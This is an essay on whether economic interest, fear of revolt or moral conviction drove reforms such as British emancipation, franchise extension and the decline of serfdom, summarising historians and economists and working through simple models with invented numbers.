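# Self-Interest and Altruism as Causes of Moral Progress, and What AI Could Change

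## What the question asks and how it could be answered

Moral progress is a lasting change in law or practice that is an improvement by most present-day moral views, such as the end of legal slavery. Since the late eighteenth century, states have outlawed slavery, extended the vote to most adults and begun to provide for the poor. Many of these reforms required people who had benefited from the old arrangement to consent, or at least to give in. Historians, economists and philosophers disagree about whether those people gave way because they stood to gain from the reform, because they feared revolt, or because they or others came to think it was right.

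British emancipation shows how hard these explanations are to tell apart. In August 1833 Parliament voted to free the slaves in most of Britain's colonies. Campaigners had been petitioning for 45 years, first against the slave trade and later against slavery itself. Less than two years before the vote, about 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica had risen against the planters. Parliament also agreed to pay the owners £20 million, which *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (Baker, 2024) puts at 40% of government spending that year. The petitions suggest that members acted from conviction and the rising suggests that they acted from fear, but the payment suggests that they still put property first.

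Historians still disagree about what caused British abolition. In *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’*, a History Today forum, James Walvin credits a broad shift in public feeling against cruelty. Nicholas Radburn agrees that morality mattered, but adds that trade with India was overtaking trade with the Caribbean, so Britain could afford to act morally. Gelien Matthews argues that revolts by enslaved people gave abolitionists the argument that persuaded Parliament, and Katie Donington thinks that several causes had to coincide. All four work from much the same events but disagree about how much each cause mattered. Testing their claims requires first defining what it means for one cause to matter more than another.

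### The terms

An elite is a group of people with enough political or economic power to grant or block a reform. An excluded group is made up of people or other beings with little or no official power over the decisions that affect them, such as slaves, labourers without the franchise (the legal right to vote), children and farm animals. Excluded groups differ greatly in leverage, meaning their ability to give or withhold something the elite cares about, such as labour, taxes, military service or peace. Enslaved Jamaicans had no vote, but they could burn an estate or refuse to cut the cane. Farm animals are valuable to their owners but cannot use that value to bargain.

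People often use the words "abolition" and "emancipation" loosely. Abolition of the slave trade means ending the buying and shipping of slaves, which Britain did in 1807. Emancipation means freeing people already in slavery.

Economic interest is the material gain or loss that a reform brings to those who decide on it. The threat of revolt is how likely the elite thinks it is that an excluded group will use force or mass disruption if refused. Moral conviction is the motive to help others because one thinks it right, even if one loses by it. Economic interest and fear of revolt are both self-interest, but the first concerns the effects of the reform itself and the second concerns the effects of refusing it. A landlord who frees his serfs because hired workers are cheaper gains from the reform, while one who frees them because they might burn his barns would rather have kept them. There are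 other selfish motives, such as party advantage, national prestige and the need for soldiers, and a good account of a particular reform has to consider them.

People have mixed motives. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the origins of the British abolition movement, Brown names only one opponent of slavery who had no other purpose that mattered to him as much, Anthony Benezet. Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's chief organiser, was 27 when it began in 1787 and wanted to make his name. Brown does not think mixed motives made the abolitionists insincere, and he seems right. To credit someone with conviction, we need to show only that he would have acted without the personal gain.

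Must a reform have a moral motive to count as moral progress at all? The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, discuss an edict of 212 CE by which the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to free men throughout the empire. Some historians suspect that he wanted more taxes, more recruits and less unrest. Buchanan and Powell distinguish three senses of the term:

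- In the "robust" sense, a change counts only if people exercised or improved their moral capacities in bringing it about. A purely strategic edict fails.
- In a weaker sense, an improvement counts whatever the human motive behind it, so the edict passes.
- In the weakest sense, which they reject, any morally desirable change counts, even a natural die-off of parasites that reduces disease.

The definition at the start of this section uses the weaker sense of moral progress. Under the robust sense, a reform that elites granted purely from self-interest could not be moral progress, so the definition would settle the dispute over motives before anyone had looked at the evidence.

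### Motive, cause and survival

Members of Parliament's motives for voting for abolition are distinct from the causes of the reform. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024) finds that members were more likely to vote for abolition if their constituents owned more slaves in colonies that had seen revolts. Leon-Ablan argues that revolts lowered the value of Caribbean property, so owners had less to defend. On this account, members acted from economic interest, but the actions of enslaved people caused the reform. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) argues instead that industrialisation gave power to manufacturers, who drew little income from slavery and whose speeches appealed to harm and fairness more than other members' did. On this account, much of the motive was conviction, but economic change caused the reform.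 "Economics ended slavery" could therefore describe either what legislators wanted or how people with particular aims gained power.

A reform may last for different reasons than the ones that brought it about. France freed its colonial slaves in 1794, during a revolt in Saint-Domingue, its richest colony, which it hoped to keep. Napoleon tried to restore slavery in 1802. He succeeded in Guadeloupe, where his troops won, and failed in Saint-Domingue, where former slaves drove out the French army and founded Haiti in 1804. The same decree had freed both populations, but whether they stayed free depended on who won the fighting.

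People can also come to believe in a rule they first obeyed because they were forced to. Buchanan and Powell consider the roughly fiftyfold fall in European homicide rates since about 1450. If stronger states and growing markets started the fall, people at first killed less because killing had become more likely to harm their own interests. Many have since come to accept the prohibition themselves, and would follow it even if no police enforced it.

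### Four meanings of "mainly driven by"

The statement that self-interest mainly drove moral progress can mean any of the following:

- Most cases: in more than half of the reforms, self-interest weighed more with the deciders than conviction did.
- Necessary condition: without self-interest on its side, the reform would not have happened.
- Timing: self-interest explains why the reform came when it did, rather than decades earlier or later.
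- Who was included: self-interest explains why the reform reached some people and passed over others.

Substitute "conviction" for "self-interest" and the rival thesis has the same four meanings. British emancipation gives a different answer under each.

Asking which cause was necessary does not settle the question, because more than one can be. Moral conviction seems to have been necessary for British emancipation, since it is hard to see how Parliament would have come to debate it without a movement that thought slavery wrong. Figueroa and Fouka cite an estimate that 20% of British men over 15 signed petitions against slavery in 1833. Compensating slave owners may also have been necessary, since their lobby held out for payment to the end. If so, economic interest was necessary too.

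Conviction explains the timing of abolition less well. UK Parliament's *The history of petitions* records that the petitions of 1788 already had over 100,000 signatures, though they concerned only the slave trade. The new factors in the early 1830s were a Whig government, the Jamaican revolt, and an electoral reform that abolished most of the small constituencies where planters had placed their allies. Baker adds that voters in the 1832 election returned over 200 candidates who had pledged to support immediate abolition. Conviction had therefore grown too, but the revolt and the new House of Commons explain most of why abolition came in 1833.

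The terms of the Act point towards economic interest. It freed enslaved children under six at once and bound all other enslaved people to unpaid "apprenticeship" under their former owners for up to six years. Only the owners received compensation. Parliament also left out East India Company territories, where courts stopped enforcing slavery only after 1843.

Counting cases raises a difficulty of its own, which is what to count as a case. Brown says that Portugal, France and the Netherlands gave up their slave trades under British diplomatic or military pressure. They could go down as three instances of governments yielding out of self-interest, or as one British campaign that reached four countries. (Brown goes further and says that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force. Haiti, at least, is an exception.)

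The philosopher Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, supplies a formula that shows why such disputes go round in circles. He defines the strength of a cause C for an effect E as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

where C₁ is the cause as it actually was, C₀ is some alternative to it, and W is everything else, held constant. For an event that either happens or does not, E is its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that emancipation by the end of 1833 had a 90% chance as things stood, a 30% chance had Jamaica stayed quiet, and a 10% chance had nobody campaigned. The revolt then has a strength of 60 points and the campaign a strength of 80. They add up to more than 90, and there is no mistake in the sum: where two causes work through each other, each can account for most of the effect. Two historians who each call their own favourite "the main cause" may both be right.

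The choice of C₀ matters just as much. The revolt of 1831–2 may have made a large difference compared with a quiet Jamaica, but its effect might look smaller compared with another rising on the scale of Demerara's in 1823, which did not bring emancipation. Northcott regards the choice as partly a matter of what interests the historian. Once someone has made that choice, the strength of the cause is a matter of fact, though often very hard to establish.

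### Evidence that can tell the motives apart

What politicians said is weaker evidence than it seems, because speakers choose arguments to suit their audience. On 15 May 1823 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in the Commons, called slavery repugnant to the British constitution and also warned the House that only justice to the slaves would prevent "a dreadful convulsion" in the West Indies. Nobody doubts Buxton's conviction, but he appealed to fear as well. Later accounts are no more reliable. Google Arts & Culture notes that electoral reform and emancipation both passed under great pressure and afterwards came to look like gestures of goodwill.

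Five kinds of evidence do better: timing, cost to the deciders, individual votes, comparison across places, and the treatment of groups without leverage.

A motive that explains a reform should have grown stronger shortly before it. If Britons had turned against the slave trade because it was no longer profitable, their campaign should have grown as the trade declined. Brown points out that the campaign began at the trade's height, and Radburn puts the traffic in 1787 at about 50,000 Africans a year. This is good evidence about motives in 1787 but weaker evidence about motives in 1833, when Parliament voted to abolish slavery. By then Jamaica's economy was faltering, though British Guiana's was not. Timing is also less useful for separating causes that arrive together, as revolt and electoral reform did.

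The natural test for conviction is whether the deciders accepted a greater loss than they expected from refusing. It is difficult to find out who bore the loss, and a country can give up a lot while the people deciding give up little. The £20 million in compensation was public money, and The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* dates the end of the resulting debt to 2015. Much of the cost therefore fell on taxpayers who had no say, many of them not yet born, whereas a member of Parliament who owned slaves stood to receive a payment.

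Records of individual votes give more direct evidence about those people. Figueroa and Fouka matched members' votes in 1833 to their sources of income. Only one manufacturer in the Commons had ties to plantations, against 30% of members with merchant interests, 15% of the gentry and 7% of those with titles. Manufacturers took the antislavery side most consistently, as one would expect from their economic interests. But the titled members, who had fewer ties to slavery than the merchants, leaned further against the plan (the difference was not statistically significant), and income alone does not explain that. The bill passed its second reading unopposed on 22 July 1833, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2023), so there is no record of how individual members voted on the principle at that stage. The votes that Figueroa and Fouka use concern the terms, chiefly how much to pay the owners and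 how to treat the apprentices.

Comparing places increases the number of observations. The same study covers 9,134 parishes and about 12,000 petitions from 1788 to 1833, and finds that parishes petitioned more as they industrialised. But a hidden third factor could have caused both. In Northcott's example, the London cholera epidemic of 1849, infection was rarer on higher ground because the water was cleaner there, and height itself had little effect. To guard against this problem, Figueroa and Fouka estimate industrial growth from coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills, which no abolitionist could have influenced. However, news of the Jamaican revolt reached the whole country, and no comparison between parishes can detect the effect of something that influenced them all at once.

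The last test is whether groups that could neither threaten nor bargain have still made gains. If leverage explained all moral progress, animals and small children would have gained nothing, yet Britain had a society against cruelty to animals by 1824. Such gains are the clearest evidence for conviction, provided that they required a sacrifice from someone and no powerful party benefited. Where these groups have gained only what required little sacrifice, the evidence favours the sceptics.

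### A short chronology

The reforms below are the main ones against which to check the competing explanations.

| Year | Place | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| 1794 | France | The Convention frees colonial slaves; Napoleon restores slavery in 1802 |
| 1804 | Haiti | Former slaves found an independent state without slavery |
| 1807 | Britain, United States | Both legislatures vote to end the import or trade of slaves |
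| 1822 | Britain | Parliament bans cruelty to cattle |
| 1832 | Britain | The first Reform Act widens the franchise among men of property |
| 1833 | Britain | Parliament passes emancipation, in force from August 1834; apprenticeship ends in 1838 |
| 1848 | France | A new republic frees colonial slaves for good and gives all men the vote |
| 1861 | Russia | The tsar frees the serfs |
| 1865 | United States | The Thirteenth Amendment ends slavery after the Civil War |
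| 1867, 1884 | Britain | Two further Reform Acts bring in many working men |
| 1870 | England and Wales | Parliament provides for elementary schools nationwide |
| 1883 | Germany | Bismarck's government introduces compulsory sickness insurance for workers |
| 1888 | Brazil | The last large slave society in the Americas frees its slaves |
| 1893 | New Zealand | Women win the vote in national elections |
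| 1908 | Britain | Parliament creates old-age pensions |
| 1918 | Britain | Nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30 gain the vote |
| 1920 | United States | The Nineteenth Amendment bars states from denying the vote on grounds of sex |
| 1994 | South Africa | Citizens of all races vote in a national election for the first time |

### Why the answer bears on forecasts

The trend in that table will last only as long as its causes. Brown thinks slavery could have survived well into the twentieth century, despite industry and machines, if British power had not backed abolition. If elites shared wealth and power because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, the gains are safe while elites still need them. *Is progress inevitable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what would happen if AI and drones removed that need. If the gains came mainly from conviction, they depend on who holds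 power and on what those people would still believe once their beliefs required sacrifices.

A right may, however, survive the loss of whatever first secured it. Parliament may have granted a right because it feared a riot, but courts, parties and habits of mind may since have come to protect it. If people then lost the power to riot, the right would be weakened less than its history suggests, unless those protections had always depended on that threat too.

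## The view that domination ended when it stopped paying

Moral objections to slavery are far older than abolition. Aristotle answered critics who called slavery contrary to nature, and it lasted for more than two thousand years after him. People who explain moral progress by economic interest argue that, since the objections were available all along, something else must have changed when slavery ended, most likely how much slavery was worth to those who could have stopped it. On this view, a form of domination can end without anyone becoming kinder. An elite gives it up once it costs more than it brings in, and is then persuaded by arguments it had long ignored.

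"Stopped paying" can mean that owners free their workers because hired labour has become cheaper. It can also mean that owners still profit, but the rest of the elite, who bear part of the cost, no longer want to protect them. The best-known economic account of British abolition is of the second kind.

### Williams on British slavery

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that planters turned to slavery because they could not find enough free workers. Land in a new colony was so cheap that labourers would rather farm for themselves than work for a planter, so planters who wanted workers had to force them. *British Capitalism and Caribbean Slavery* (1988), a volume on Williams's legacy, traces this explanation to nineteenth-century economists. Williams concluded that racism developed later to justify slavery.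 If planters adopted slavery because it was profitable, it could end when it stopped being profitable.

His argument about abolition runs as follows:

1. Britain ran its empire as a protected market. The islands sent their sugar to Britain, where high duties kept foreign sugar out. While the trade was growing, merchants, shipowners and manufacturers gained from it along with the planters, and some of the profits paid for early industry.
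2. The American Revolution broke up this system. The islands lost easy access to North American food and timber, and French planters undersold them. Williams dates an "uninterrupted decline" of the British West Indies from 1776.
3. British industry outgrew the islands. Manufacturers who could sell to the whole world wanted customers in places such as Brazil, which could pay in sugar only if Britain let the sugar in.
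4. Protection was now a cost to almost everyone except the planters, because it kept sugar dear and foreign markets half closed.
5. Parliament therefore took away the planters' privileges one at a time. It ended the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833, and in 1846 it began to remove the duties that protected colonial sugar. Williams treats the three votes as one attack on monopoly. He adds that the islands were growing more sugar than they could sell, so the first two votes also relieved a glut.

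In 1846, only thirteen years after voting for emancipation, Parliament opened the British market to sugar that slaves had grown in Cuba and Brazil. This is evidence against the view that Parliament acted from moral conviction about slavery. It is weaker evidence about the 1833 vote, since free trade had gained many supporters in between.

Williams accepted that the abolitionists were sincere and that they led the attack on slavery, but he thought they would have failed against the planters of fifty years earlier, who had most of commercial Britain behind them. Later historians have disputed his facts. Roger Anstey and Seymour Drescher, whose work FEE's *Ideas and the Abolition of Slavery* (2002) summarises, found that slavery was at its most profitable when the campaign began. Figueroa and Fouka find little sign that MPs' views on free trade drove their votes in 1833.

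### When coercion pays

Even if Williams was wrong about Britain, coercion might still end elsewhere because owners find free labour cheaper. Adam Smith gave the classic argument in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He thought slave labour was "in the end the dearest of any", although it seems to cost the owner only the slave's keep. Someone who can own nothing has no reason to work more than he must.

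Smith then had to explain why anybody kept slaves. He suggested that people enjoy ordering others about, and that sugar was so profitable that planters could afford the waste, while corn growers could not. He inferred from the Pennsylvania Quakers' recent resolution to free their slaves that they could not have owned very many.

A simple inequality makes the argument easier to check. Suppose a hired worker produces goods worth F and earns a wage w, so the employer keeps F − w. A coerced worker produces eF, where e is his effort relative to a free worker's. The employer spends s on his subsistence and g on guarding him, and keeps eF − s − g. Coercion is the more profitable choice when

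w − s > g + (1 − e)F

The left side is what the employer saves by paying for subsistence instead of a wage. The right side is the cost of guarding plus the output lost to poor effort. With F = 10, w = 6, s = 2 and g = 1, the employer saves 4. If e is 0.8, coercion costs him 3 and he coerces. If e is 0.6, it costs him 5 and he hires. The table keeps subsistence at 2 and varies the other numbers, all of which are invented.

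| Case | F | w | e | g | Kept from a hired worker | Kept from a coerced worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair effort | 10 | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Poor effort | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Fair effort, lower wage | 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Poor effort, output and wage double | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Skilled work, output and wage double | 20 | 12 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

In the fourth row, output has doubled and the slave still works badly, but free workers have become so expensive that coercion now pays where it did not before. This goes against the common belief that economic growth makes slavery obsolete. Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, final version 1970) makes the same point with a nearly identical inequality. Technical progress widens the gap in output between free and forced workers, but it also raises the free worker's wage, and we cannot tell from theory alone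 which effect will be larger. Eli Whitney's cotton gin made American slavery much more profitable, and Domar saw no good evidence that it was dying out before the Civil War.

Skilled work is different if it changes e and g, as in the last row. An overseer can see whether a gang is cutting cane fast enough, but he cannot easily tell whether a craftsman is doing his best, and a resentful craftsman can ruin costly materials. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) adds another reason. In its model, employers coerce their most productive workers hardest, so a coerced worker has good reason to avoid learning skills useful only to his present master and to learn ones that would help him elsewhere if he got away. This may be why coercion has been most common in hard, low-skilled work.

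Falling wages also make coercion pointless. Domar imagines a farming society whose population keeps growing until a free labourer earns barely enough to live on. Hiring him then costs little more than keeping a slave and causes less trouble, while land has become scarce enough for its owners to live on rent. The slaves become free, in Domar's words, "provided they stay poor". Their freedom would still count as moral progress, though they might eat no better than before.

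Smith's assumption about effort may also be wrong. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion makes people work harder. An employer who wants effort from a free worker has to reward good results, and he pays the reward more often when the worker succeeds more often. If the worker cannot safely refuse the job, the employer can offer smaller rewards, so effort costs him less and he demands more of it. That would put e above 1. The result fits the view of the economic historians Fogel and Engerman that slavery in the American South was productive.

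Acemoglu and Wolitzky nonetheless find that coercion always makes society worse off in total, because it is an expensive way of taking from workers. But owners care little about that total. Domar notes that abolition may clearly benefit the nation and still cost each slaveholder money, so slaveholders will not necessarily free anyone on their own. Other people have to force them to, and Williams's argument was about why those people would want to.

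### Labour shortage after the Black Death

Domar's hypothesis was originally about how serfdom begins. He argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together. Where land is free, a peasant can live off his own plot and will not work for anyone who pays him less than the plot yields, so a landowner has nothing to live on. The American North had free land and free farmers, and therefore few great estates. Russia had plenty of land too, but its rulers wanted a landowning class to fight their wars and supported it by tying peasants to the estates, so that peasants who had been free before 1550 were serfs a hundred years later.

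Labour scarcity divided Russian landowners over serfdom. The great magnates favoured free movement because they could offer peasants better terms and lure them away from smaller estates. The smaller landholders wanted the state to ban it. In 1610 and 1611, when leaders of the gentry militia were negotiating to put a Polish prince on the throne in Moscow, they insisted on a clause forbidding peasants to move.

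The Black Death is a test of whether scarce labour encourages coercion. After 1348 it killed a third or more of Europe's people, making labour scarce across the continent at once. If scarcity encourages coercion, serfdom should have tightened everywhere. It did tighten in much of eastern Europe over the following centuries, but in western Europe it had greatly declined by 1500.

Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little value here. He considered whether English landlords had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but gave the idea up because recorded exports of English wool fell by 27% between 1350 and 1400. He fell back on a political explanation, that landlords were too divided to get firm laws out of the government. Those who had lost most of their tenants would have wanted peasants to be free to move, since they hoped to attract some, while those who had lost few would have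 wanted to keep the tenants they had.

Other historians, including M. M. Postan and later Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas, argued that the scarcity of labor itself freed the peasants, because a serf who left his lord after the plague could find an empty farm or a place in a town workshop. In the inequality, scarcity raises the wage w, which gives the lord more reason to coerce, but it also raises g, because serfs with somewhere to go are harder to keep.

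Robert Brenner rejected both theories in 1976. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) recounts that he denied the balance of land and labour had any effect on serfdom. Population had fallen in both east and west, so the fall could not explain why they diverged. Brenner explained the divergence by the relative strength of lords and peasants. Many western villages had long experience of acting together against their lords over rents and common land. Villages east of the Elbe were often newer, lords had organised their settlement, and their peasants were less able to resist. The same shortage of workers therefore brought western peasants better terms and eastern peasants heavier labour dues.

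Acemoglu and Wolitzky show how a shortage of workers could either increase or reduce coercion. In their model, a worker who refuses an employer's terms ends up with u − h, where u is what she could get elsewhere and h is the harm the employer can do her before she escapes. A shortage raises the price of what the employer sells, which makes her work more valuable to him and coercion more tempting. But it also raises u, which makes her harder to coerce. Coercion increases only if the price effect is larger. They suggest that in eastern Europe the loss of population did more to raise farm prices than to improve peasants' alternatives. Towns there were fewer and weaker, so a runaway was less likely to find work in one.

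Brenner probably went too far in denying economics any role. Klein and Ogilvie find that economic conditions, as well as politics, helped to shape serfdom in Bohemia. But Brenner's main objection stands, because a lord's material interest in coercion depends on whether he can enforce it. Peasants who can leave, or who can resist together, make coercion unprofitable. When western lords gave up serfdom because it was no longer profitable, the serfs' bargaining power was part of what had made it so.

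### Why husbands gave up power

The inequality is less useful for explaining domination within the family. In early nineteenth-century England and the United States, a married woman had essentially no legal rights because all authority rested with her husband (Doepke and Tertilt 2009). Male legislators, elected by men, later gave wives property rights, decades before women could vote in national elections. Doepke and Tertilt call this a "voluntary renunciation of power by men" and ask what men gained from it.

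In their model, a woman's legal rights determine how much say she has in her marriage. Each man wants his own wife to have no rights but other men's wives to have some, partly because he wants his daughter to be safe from a bad husband. He also wants his children to marry well-educated people, and couples spend more on schooling when the mother has more say. The same law applies to every household, so he has to weigh what he would lose as a husband against what he would gain as a father. When schooling is of little use, he votes to keep his power. Doepke and Tertilt argue that technological change then made education more valuable, which increased the gain to fathers until enough of them preferred reform. They support the argument with evidence from the history of women's rights in both countries.

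The model explains why men might have wanted the reform without any pressure from women, but women did press for it. In 1856 Barbara Leigh Smith and her allies organised petitions to Parliament for a married women's property law, fourteen years before the first such Act. A group without the vote can still embarrass, persuade and lobby, and leaving this out of the model overstates men's initiative. It is also doubtful how selfish the men in the model are, since a father who gives up power for his daughter's sake is putting someone else first, even if he cares only about his own family.

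### Morris on energy and values

Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian, extends the economic view from laws to moral beliefs. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) he argues that how a society captures energy determines which values flourish in it over the long run. Foragers move around and own little, so they have little use for rulers and treat one another more or less as equals. Farming societies need people to defend land, store grain and do heavy work under direction, and they came to regard kings, patriarchs and forced labour as natural. Fossil fuels then made work so productive that employers could attract free people with wages. Industrial economies also did better when people could move, learn and choose their jobs, so belief in equality spread.

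Morris's explanation relies on competition and does not require anyone to have worked this out. Societies whose values suit their economy grow richer and stronger, and others copy them or lose to them. The industrial North's defeat of the slaveholding South fits this pattern well.

His account of forced labour is harder to reconcile with Domar's. Morris thinks farming societies used force because the wages they could offer were too low to draw free people away from their own households. Yet in the inequality a high wage is a reason to coerce, so rising wages alone would not have ended slavery. Industry would also have had to make forced workers less productive or harder to guard. That is plausible in a machine shop but much less so in the cotton fields of the South, which supplied the steam-powered mills of Lancashire.

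Another objection is that people in the same economy often disagree about what is right. The Pennsylvania Quakers who freed their slaves in the 1770s lived in the same farming society as the neighbours who kept theirs. Figueroa and Fouka found a similar division in industrial Britain in their study of which prominent men joined the anti-slavery society founded in 1787. Manufacturers were more likely to join than men in other occupations, as Morris would expect, but being a Quaker was a stronger predictor. Morris could reply that he is explaining which values win over centuries, and that we should expect a few dissenters in any age. But then his theory does little to explain why Parliament acted in 1833 and not fifty years later, or to show what would have happened if those dissenters had never organised.

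## The view that rights were conceded to prevent revolt

An elite may give up something it still benefits from because keeping it has become dangerous. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, brought electoral reform to Parliament in 1831, he said that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, and that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". He expected his class to lose something through reform but much more in a revolution.

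Fear of revolt explains why an elite makes concessions, but not why it concedes the vote. Once the poor are a majority of voters, they can tax the rich every year. A frightened elite could instead hand out money until the unrest ended, and keep its power. Acemoglu and Robinson offered an influential answer in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They later developed it into a book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, which explains it without equations in the chapter *Our Argument* (2006). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) discussed this work at length when it gave them a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics.

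### Why money is not enough

Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish two kinds of political power. De jure power, such as a vote or a seat in Parliament, comes from laws and institutions. De facto power is what a group can do by force or disruption. In an undemocratic state the elite holds all the de jure power, but the poor outnumber the elite and sometimes have de facto power.

People without rights can rarely threaten revolt for long. Thousands of them must organise at the same time and keep going, and the army must be unable or unwilling to stop them. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Theory of Political Transitions* predicts that the threat will be greatest in a crisis, such as a depression or a lost war.

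At such a moment the elite can offer money. The poor can trust that this year's payment will come, because they are still in the streets, but they have much less reason to trust that next year's will. By then the crowds may have gone home, and the elite will have both the power and the motive to stop paying. The elite therefore has a commitment problem. It might gladly make a binding promise to prevent the revolt, but it cannot do so while it keeps all the power. The poor may then revolt even though both sides would have preferred a deal. Napoleon's attempt to restore slavery in the French colonies shows that such distrust can be reasonable.

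The vote deals with the commitment problem by changing who will make decisions next year. In 1839 J. R. Stephens, a Chartist (a campaigner for working men's votes), called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question, a bread and cheese question". He wanted every working man to have a good coat, a good roof and a good dinner. A crowd strong enough to win the vote could have demanded food directly, but as Acemoglu and Robinson point out, that would have fed people only for the day. With the vote, they could hope to secure food in the future too.

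The elite might take the vote back once the danger has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is harder than stopping a payment, because people form parties and unions to make use of the vote and will fight to keep what they have built. An elected government may also have more control over the army. The vote is therefore a more believable promise than money, though not a certain one. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848 and took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850.

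The same problem can destroy a democracy. Voters who fear a coup may promise the rich lower taxes, but the rich know that voters can break the promise once the threat has passed. The rich therefore have a reason to seize power while they can.

### When revolt pays

Suppose the elite receives a share T of national income, so the poor receive 1 − T. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a fraction M of all income. The poor then share what is left, 1 − M, and the elite gets nothing. The poor gain from revolt when

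1 − M > 1 − T, which is the same as T > M

The poor gain from a revolt if the elite's share of income is larger than the share the fighting would destroy. The number of poor people makes no difference, because the same people divide the income whether or not they revolt.

If T is 0.6 and M is 0.4, the poor have 40% of income now and would have 60% after a revolt, so they would gain by revolting. If T is 0.3 and M is still 0.4, the poor already have 70% and a revolt would leave them with 60%, so the elite can safely refuse to make concessions.

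In most years M is 1, which means the poor are too disorganised to win anything by revolting. In a dangerous year M falls to a lower value, such as 0.4. Let q be the chance that any later year will also be dangerous.

Whether money can prevent a revolt depends on q. Suppose that the state can move at most G from rich to poor in a year, perhaps because the rich would hide their wealth from any higher tax. The elite pays G in dangerous years and nothing in quiet ones. Suppose also that people value next year's income at a fraction b of this year's. Poor people deciding in a dangerous year can then expect an average yearly income, weighted towards the near future, of

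1 − T + G × [1 − b(1 − q)]

The bracket is the weight of the dangerous years. If danger is permanent (q = 1), the bracket equals 1 and the poor count on the full payment every year. If danger will never return (q = 0), it shrinks to 1 − b, because only this year's payment counts. Money therefore prevents revolt when

G × [1 − b(1 − q)] ≥ T − M

Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lectures, derives a fuller version that includes the waste caused by taxation.

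With T = 0.6 and M = 0.4 again, the elite has to make up a gap of 0.2. Let G be 0.3, half of the elite's income, and let b be 0.9. If danger returns in eight years out of ten, the expected payments are worth 0.246 and the poor accept them. If it returns in one year out of ten, they are worth only 0.057 and the poor revolt. The break-even chance of danger returning in a given year is about 63%. With the vote, the poor can tax the rich in quiet years too, so they receive the full 0.3 every year, which is enough to prevent a revolt however rarely danger returns.

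### Transfers, votes or force

The elite can also use force. Repression destroys property and may bring foreign sanctions, and if it fails, the elite may lose everything. Let R be its average yearly cost to the elite, as a share of national income and allowing for the risk of failure. The elite then compares three costs:

- Transfers cost T − M on average, where they work at all, because the elite pays just enough to make revolt not worthwhile.
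- The vote costs G every year.
- Repression costs R.

When transfers would prevent a revolt, an elite loses less by making them than by extending the vote. It therefore extends the vote only when the poor would not trust its promises and it would lose more by using force than by accepting democracy. All the numbers in the table are invented, with M fixed at 0.4 and G at half of T.

| Elite's share, T | Chance that danger returns, q | Cost of transfers | Cost of the vote | Cost of repression | What the elite does |
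|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.1 | None needed | 0.15 | 0.35 | Concedes nothing |
| 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Pays transfers |
| 0.60 | 0.1 | Not enough | 0.30 | 0.35 | Extends the vote |
| 0.60 | 0.1 | Not enough | 0.30 | 0.25 | Represses |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | Not enough | 0.375 | 0.35 | Represses |

The result in the third row depends on repression doing lasting harm. If danger returns only one year in ten, the elite rarely has to use force. Even if each use cost it a whole year's income, the average cost would be only 0.11, far less than the 0.30 that granting the vote costs. But force can also fail. If the risk of failure were repression's only drawback, the elite in the third row would prefer to grant the vote once force had more than about a one-in-three chance of failing each time. So the theory works only if the elite doubts its army or expects repression to damage the economy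 for years.

The division between paying and extending the vote is also less sharp than it appeared in 2000. Acemoglu and Robinson issued a correction in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2018). According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in The Journal of Politics, the correction concerned the original paper's first proposition, which specifies when the elite pays and when it extends the vote. Acemoglu's later lectures include a middle range in which the elite extends the vote only some of the time and some risk of revolt remains.

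The elite would like to delay giving the poor the vote. If the poor were sure of getting it at the next crisis, they might accept money in this one, which would let the elite delay. But if the elite delayed every time, the poor would stop accepting money. Neither always conceding nor always delaying can last, so the poor cannot be sure what the elite will do. In the example with T at 0.6, and leaving repression aside, this uncertainty arises when the danger of revolt returns in about 15% to 63% of years.

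The poor can also make the elite's promises more believable by threatening to revolt at the next opportunity if the elite breaks them. In the lectures, this threat lets the elite credibly promise some payment in quiet years, but the amount is limited because the next opportunity may be a long way off.

### Less obvious predictions

In the model, the best-organised workers may not need the vote, because an elite that expects to face them again next year has a reason to keep paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in nineteenth-century Europe, got a welfare state before real democracy, while Britain and France, whose workers were less organised, extended the vote. But workers who rely on their organisation in this way have nothing else to protect them if it collapses.

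Greater inequality (a larger T) gives the poor more to gain from revolt and the elite more to lose from democracy. In the table, the elite concedes nothing when its share is 0.30, extends the vote at 0.60 and represses at 0.75. Above 0.80, even the vote would not satisfy the poor, because half of the elite's income would no longer be enough. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect democracy to emerge most often at moderate inequality. They place Singapore at the equal end, Britain in the middle and South Africa before 1994 at the unequal end.

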